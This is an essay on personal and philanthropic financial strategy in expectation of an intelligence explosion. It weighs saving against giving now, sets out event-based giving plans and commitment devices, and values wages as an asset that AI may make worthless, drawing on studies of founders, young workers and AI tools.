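In *AI #181*, from August 2026, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls MacAskill's position "bonkers" and argues that anyone who expects an intelligence explosion soon should spend their philanthropic money as quickly as possible to make it go well. If they wait, he says, they may already be dead, or humanity may have lost. If things are going well, funding will be abundant and the best chances to affect the outcome will have passed. He does not object to saving for personal use or hedging across different futures.

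Zvi leaves out a possible period in which humans are still in control, important decisions are still open, and some good causes still lack money. MacAskill and Davidson's plan depends on such a period. Let u be the chance that the donor's money is ready during it. With the growth R and relative value m from the rule for saving, waiting is better when

u·R·m > 1

If investments grow tenfold and a dollar does as much good then as now, waiting does more good than spending now as long as u is above 10%. If new money has made each dollar a tenth as useful, waiting breaks even only if u is 100%. Zvi can accept very high returns and still reject the plan because he thinks u or m is tiny. Both sides could be partly right, because the fastest intelligence explosions probably bring the highest returns and leave the least time to spend them.

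The three positions seem to rest on different assumptions:

| | Length of the explosion | Human control during it |
|---|---|---|
| MacAskill and Davidson | Long enough to give in several rounds, perhaps years | Donors still own their money and can direct AI workers |
| Manifund | Too short to build organisations and experience from nothing | Much weaker than today |
| Zvi | The most important chances come before savings have paid off | Either already lost or no longer in much danger |

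The disagreement about control is sharpest over alignment. MacAskill has suggested that donors could let an aligned AI run their foundation. Manifund answers that waiting for better AI and then handing it hundreds of billions of dollars to solve alignment sounds like letting AI take over. This is a strong objection to saving money for alignment research, because the donor would have to trust the AI before it had done the work meant to make it trustworthy. The objection is weaker for buying drug designs, because human scientists can test them.

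The forum post *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage?* says that anyone trying to improve the long-run future must consider both the default chance of avoiding an AI takeover and the opportunities for improvement. One reader of Manifund's essay complained that MacAskill hardly talks about risk in the podcast. MacAskill's follow-up conversation with Mia Taylor, Forethought's *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures* (2026), is about challenges beyond takeover. His plan is more convincing for those challenges. A large donor could therefore give early to prevent a takeover and hold money for problems that will matter only if humans keep control.

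Zvi also objects that investing in AI makes the danger arrive sooner. This effect is clearest when a donor buys new shares from a private AI developer, which can spend the money on computers. When she buys existing shares from another investor, the company receives nothing directly, but a higher share price makes it easier for the company to raise money later.

### Keeping a promise to give

A donor who waits may also stop wanting to give. If there is a 3% chance each year that she abandons the plan, she has a 74% chance of still following it after ten years. At 10% a year, the chance is 35%. The intelligence explosion would probably make the plan harder to keep to. Someone whose $100,000 had become $1 million might want to buy beachfront property instead, and someone who had lost her job might need the money to live on.

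MacAskill and Davidson discuss ways for donors to bind themselves, such as irrevocably giving control of the money to an independent foundation that must follow a written constitution. In the later conversation, MacAskill and Taylor suggest that wealthy donors consider letting other people direct much of their giving. Giving up control protects the money from the donor's future selfishness, but also prevents her from changing her mind for good reasons.

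AI could help people learn facts much faster, but another Forethought essay from November 2026 argues that real changes in values come from experience and practice over a human lifetime. An AI system could tell a donor what she would value after long reflection without making her value it. She would also have to decide which AI system to trust with her money, and no AI could settle that for her. A foundation's constitution should therefore probably fix a broad purpose, such as protecting people from pandemics, and leave the methods open.

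A small saver can commit herself to giving money to charity by putting it in a donor-advised fund. She can't take it back, which stops her from spending it on a holiday but also means she can't use it for rent. The fund doesn't commit her to a particular cause or date, so she should write those down herself and perhaps show them to a friend.

### A plan based on events

Most small donors don't have a strong reason to wait. Some do, such as an employee who can't yet sell her company shares, or someone who wants to fund a kind of project that doesn't exist yet. These donors could choose in advance which events would prompt them to give, because a fixed date might be wrong by years, and without a plan they could keep waiting for a better moment until it was too late.

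Here is an example for a saver who has set aside $30,000 for influence spending and has a separate emergency fund:

| Event | What she does |
|---|---|
| A charity she trusts shows that AI workers are doing good work it used to have to hire people for | Gives $10,000 |
| Independent evaluators find that AI research is running at five times its earlier speed | Gives another $10,000 within two weeks |
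| Her government announces plans to freeze or take over private investments | Gives whatever remains at once |
| None of these has happened by the end of 2032 | Gives the money away over the next three years |
| She loses her job and has less than six months' expenses left | Stops giving until her income is secure |

The second event has a rough starting point, since METR's researchers estimate that AI development at Anthropic is about twice as fast as in earlier years. But public evidence may arrive late. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical hacking abilities in its unreleased model Astra. Its statement, quoted by Zvi, says it had reached this conclusion only the night before. Outsiders had to rely on the company to tell them. A saver should therefore act on fairly uncertain signs, because giving too late may achieve nothing, while giving too early loses her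 some investment growth.

She also has to be able to get at the money. She may have to pay a penalty to withdraw early from a retirement account, and she may be unable to sell shares in a private company within two weeks. Keeping the first $10,000 in cash makes sense.

Taxes can take a large part of the rest. If she bought shares for $2,000 and they are now worth $20,000, a 20% tax on the gain costs her $3,600 when she sells. In some countries, including the United States, she can avoid this tax by giving the shares themselves to a charity or a donor-advised fund. Where donations also reduce income tax, they save her the most while she still has a salary, which is a reason to put money into a donor-advised fund before she loses her job to AI.

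An individual can decide in an evening, while a foundation's board may meet only four times a year. But she probably can't judge an unfamiliar project that quickly, especially if fraudsters are using AI to write excellent applications. She could give $100 now to each of two or three charities. Their reports over the next year would help her decide which of them should get the $10,000.

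## Ambitious work now compared with accumulating capital

For most people under forty, future wages are worth far more than current savings. L Rudolf L expects AI to end exceptional success through work, so he advises people to use their working years before then to try for it. At the end of his essay he writes that "right now is a great time to do something ambitious" and that AI could bring "the last and greatest opportunity for human ambition". In the thread below it, he pointed out that he had encouraged people to "do ambitious things pre-AGI, rather than focus on safe capital accumulation". He would be sad if a reader took a job in quantitative finance because of the essay, and slightly sad if someone gave up an ambitious plan in order to collect a safe fortune at Anthropic.

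He expects some careers to close to people sooner than others. Entrepreneurs benefit from AI at first, since a small team can do more without hiring, but lose out once investors can pay for AI systems to run companies. In the hard sciences, he thinks human achievement will probably end within a few years. Politics may change least, because voters will probably still want a human and politicians make the rules. A mathematician would therefore have more reason to start ambitious work now than someone who wants to enter politics.

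Scott Alexander similarly argues in *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership* that if these are the last years in which anyone can become rich, they are also the last in which anyone can change the world, because a person who could change the world could get paid for doing it, or for not doing it. If so, people still have to decide which of the two to pursue in those years.

### Labour as an asset that may expire

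A worker's future wages can be valued like an investment. If she earns w a year after tax, discounts the future at a rate r, and has a chance a each year of her labour permanently losing its value, her future wages are worth about

w/(r + a)

Each year of delay reduces the present value of a wage by r because the money comes later, and by a because it may never come. The next table assumes a wage of $100,000 and r = 5%.

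| Yearly chance of losing its value (a) | Value of future wages | Equivalent income for ever | Chance her labour is still valuable in five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $2 million | $100,000 | 100% |
| 5% | $1 million | $50,000 | 78% |
| 10% | $667,000 | $33,000 | 61% |
| 20% | $400,000 | $20,000 | 37% |

The formula ignores retirement, which matters mostly when a is small. If she stopped work after 35 years, the first value would fall to $1.65 million, while the third would hardly change. The formula also assumes a constant wage. If wages grew by 5% a year until they collapsed, as can happen in Korinek and Suh's model, her future wages would be worth $1 million at a = 10%.

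The last column supports using her labour boldly now. At a = 10%, if she puts off a project for five years, she has a 39% chance of never being able to do it. Damage to her career also costs her less. A break from her profession that permanently cut her wage by 20% would cost her $400,000 if her labour will always be valuable, but only $133,000 at a = 10%.

The third column supports earning and saving. At a = 10%, her $100,000 a year is worth only as much as $33,000 a year forever, so she is living far beyond her means if she spends all of it. Each year without pay also costs her 15% of what she can still expect to earn, compared with 5% when a is zero.

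One commenter on *Rational retirement plans* suggests that people in their twenties focus on becoming more productive and useful, and worry less about retirement savings. But long training becomes less attractive as a rises. A qualification that adds $5,000 a year to her pay is worth $100,000 at a = 0 but only $33,000 at a = 10%, so a $50,000 course would no longer pay for itself.

### What is happening to young workers

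The value of *a* probably differs a lot between workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used payroll records for millions of Americans up to June 2026 and found no widespread job losses. However, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of young people in less exposed work. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

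If AI caused the whole gap after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, it reduced young people's employment in these jobs by about 6% a year. This makes a value of *a* well above zero plausible for beginners, although it isn't the same as a 6% chance of one person's skills becoming worthless, since she can change occupation. The cause is still in dispute. Fortune (2026) reports that critics immediately challenged an earlier version of the research. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, notes that other researchers have found weaker hiring of exposed young workers in the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022. If hiring weakened before ChatGPT's release, something else must have contributed.

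This makes it riskier for a graduate to leave a good first job for an ambitious project, because a similar job may not exist if the project fails. A graduate who can't find such a job gives up much less by trying something ambitious.

### How founders do

Starting a company is the best-documented form of ambitious work. *Dilution vs. Risk Taking* (Azevedo, Scheuer and colleagues, 2025) studied about 180,000 founders of American companies that raised venture capital, which is money from funds that buy stakes in young, risky firms. In 74% of cases, the founders as a group got nothing when the company was sold, went public or closed. When the group did get something, each founder had a 38% chance of having already left with no shares. Overall, 84% of founders received nothing for their shares.

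The average was still $7.2 million after tax, because the top 2% of founders took 80% of the money. *The Burden of the Nondiversifiable Risk of Entrepreneurship* (Hall and Woodward, 2010) used older data and found a lower average, $5.8 million, but slightly better odds, since almost three-quarters of founders received nothing. Many people who start a company never raise venture capital, so a typical person with an idea shouldn't assume they have even a 16% chance.

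Azevedo and colleagues also calculated the largest pay cut someone should accept to become a founder. The answer depends on η, because a person who gains little from a second million has little reason to take risks to get it. All the figures assume savings of $1 million.

| After-tax pay in a job | Largest pay cut if η = 0 | If η = 0.9 | If η = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $194,000 | $463,000 | $58,000 | $24,000 |
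| $367,000 | $463,000 | $77,000 | $35,000 |
| $1,128,000 | $463,000 | $124,000 | $67,000 |

A founder's shares bring in an average of $463,000 for each year of work, but a fairly cautious person should value them at less than a sixth of that. So on money alone, most people would do better to keep their jobs. 80,000 Hours' *Salary or startup?* (2012) argues that people who want to help others can gain more from risky careers. If a charity can use the ten-millionth dollar nearly as well as the first, a founder who plans to give the money away should be closer to risk-neutral (η = 0), at least after setting aside enough to live on.

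Founders also need time to reach a public listing or a sale. Companies in Azevedo and colleagues' data were on average 7.2 years old when they went public and 7.7 when another firm bought them. At a = 10%, a company founded today has slightly less than an even chance of reaching either age before the transition. If the transition came first, a founder whose company was still operating would own shares in it, but those could lose their value if AI made the company's product easy to copy.

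Ordinary self-employment is less extreme. *Tax data reveal rewards and risks of self-employment* (Horwich, 2025) describes American tax records from 2000 to 2015, in which the self-employed earned almost 60% more than employees on average. But most of the self-employed reported lower earnings than employees with similar skills and education.

### What AI tools have changed so far

L Rudolf L's advice would be more convincing if today's AI let individuals achieve things that used to take a large company. So far, it has helped people launch products much more than it has helped them succeed. *Generative AI Fuels Solo Entrepreneurship, but Teams Still Lead at the Top* (Kim, Kang and Song, 2026) examined 160,000 launches on Product Hunt, a website where people present new digital products. Launches rose by 40% in the year after ChatGPT appeared, and by 2025 launches by one person had grown nearly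 90% more than launches by teams. But 97% of the solo products had no update within a year, and teams' share of the daily top ten rose from 50% to 53%. Launch-day rankings measure attention rather than profit, so they could miss some profitable products.

Company registrations in China show a similar change in who starts firms. In *AI as "Co-founder"*, Cai, Gu and colleagues (2025) found that generative AI led to more small firms, with less capital and fewer founders, and that the effect was strongest among people starting their first company.

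Software developers also produce much more code without producing much more that people use. *AI boosts worker productivity* (Eastwood) reports that developers with AI tools wrote up to 180% more code than those without but released only 30% more software. New apps became more common, but downloads didn't rise to match. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), the source of these figures, puts the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort at 0.25, so the two are strong complements. Human effort still limits how much software is released. This supports L Rudolf L's view that human work is especially valuable for now, though it also means that AI can't yet do most of an ambitious project for its owner.

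The best evidence that small firms can do much more comes from *Mapping AI into Production* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2026), an experiment with 515 start-ups. *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, reports that every firm received AI tools and technical training, but only a randomly chosen group also saw case studies of how other companies had reorganised their work around AI. That group earned 1.9 times as much revenue as the others and wanted 39.5% less outside investment, without wanting more staff. The revenue gains were largest among the top tenth of firms.

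One start-up went from nothing to $40,000 in revenue during the ten-week programme. That is impressive for ten weeks but not an outlier, and the firms had been selected as fast-growing. The lower need for investment may matter more to an individual, because modest savings can then pay for a more serious attempt.

### Three people with the same savings

Three hypothetical thirty-year-olds each have $60,000 in savings that earn 5% a year after inflation. Each could take home $100,000 a year in an ordinary job and spends $50,000 a year. One keeps such a job, one founds a company, and one moves into AI policy research.

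| | Take-home pay | Savings after five years | Years of spending this covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saver | $100,000 | $353,000 | 7.1 |
| Founder | $50,000 | $77,000, plus shares that will probably be worthless | 1.5 |
| Policy researcher | $60,000 | $132,000 | 2.6 |

At a = 10%, there is a 39% chance that their labour loses its value within those five years. If that happened, the saver would be by far the safest, unless the founder had already been lucky. If the founder cares only about his own life, he should probably have kept a job. He is giving up $50,000 a year, twice the pay cut recommended in the table at η = 2 for someone with far more savings and a higher salary. He might still be right to do it if he loves the work or wants to build something that nobody else will.

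The policy researcher's choice depends on who would have done her job otherwise. The saver could donate $40,000 a year and still save as much as she does, and that donation would pay two-thirds of another researcher's $60,000 salary. If the second-best candidate for her post would have done it 80% as well, she adds only a fifth of a researcher by taking it, although that candidate may do other useful work instead. The saver then does more for AI policy, provided the donation pays for someone who would not otherwise be hired. If nobody suitable would have taken her post, she does more.

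### Why many people might not follow the advice

The most obvious objection is that hardly anyone can change the course of AI. In *thoughts on the eve of agi* (February 2025), a computer science student considered L Rudolf L's and Kokotajlo's arguments. He doubted that he could learn enough to help with alignment within six years, and he didn't think the field was short of early-career people. He conceded that a researcher like him might become much more valuable during the transition. L Rudolf L still persuaded him to work out what he found meaningful before AGI, instead of "blindly accumulating capital".

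His doubts are reasonable, but an ambitious project needn't be about AI. Alexander encourages his readers to make art, discover something or start a group house. Someone who has always wanted to write a great novel may have a good reason to do it before AI writes better ones, even if she can't influence any AI company. She wants the achievement itself, and more money wouldn't replace it.

The risk of failure is a serious objection to choosing ambitious work over saving. If transformative AI arrives late, a person who has spent ten years on failed projects may reach old age with very little money. If it arrives soon, she may have no savings just when employers stop hiring beginners. People who advise others to be bold often had enough money to recover from failure themselves.

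Hurrying can also harm others. Alexander jokes that people who get everything wrong will still be remembered, since even Pontius Pilate has "immortality of a sort". That may console someone who wants fame, but it doesn't help the people harmed by the mistake. A founder who thinks she has two years left might release an AI product without testing its security, and a campaigner might push through a badly written law that discredits better ones. If L Rudolf L is right that society may soon stop changing, such mistakes could last a very long time. Someone who accepts his argument therefore has reason both to start soon and to check her work more carefully than usual.

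### Savings that pay for risks

Ambitious work can itself produce capital. Successful founders own shares, and so do many early employees of AI companies. L Rudolf L imagines that important people in the future will owe their position to an uncle's work on the technical staff at OpenAI.

Savings also make ambitious work less risky financially. In the working-paper version of their study, Hall and Woodward calculated that someone with η = 2 and less than $0.7 million would be better off in a salaried job than in a venture-backed start-up. With more savings, the same person could sensibly choose the start-up. A commenter on *Rational retirement plans* suggests that, with enough money, a person who expects AI soon could quit her job and work on alignment for a few years, or pay somebody else to do it.

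The tax records give some reason to doubt that savings matter so much. Horwich reports that people with more housing wealth or more income from financial assets were no more likely to become self-employed. Many of those who became self-employed may have gone into work that paid from the first month, such as plumbing or consulting, which requires less savings than two years of unpaid research. The economists who analysed the records also concluded that taking the income risk was rational only for people with some protection against the worst outcomes.

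A worker's saving rate determines how fast she can build that protection. If she saves a fraction s of her pay and would spend the same amount each year without a job, each year of work pays for s/(1 − s) years without work. Saving 20% buys three months, saving 50% buys a year, and saving 75% buys three years. Spending less increases her savings and lowers the cost of each year off.

She also has to decide when to stop saving and start the project. If the opportunity has a 10% chance of disappearing each year, waiting another year is worthwhile only if the extra money raises her chance of success by more than about a tenth, for example from 20% to above 22%. Going from one year's expenses to two could easily do that, since many projects take longer than a year, but going from five to six probably couldn't.

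She may not need to quit her job at first. With AI tools, she could build a first version of many products in the evenings, and most of the solo projects on Product Hunt never got past a first version. If nobody wants the product, it is much better to find out while she still has a salary.
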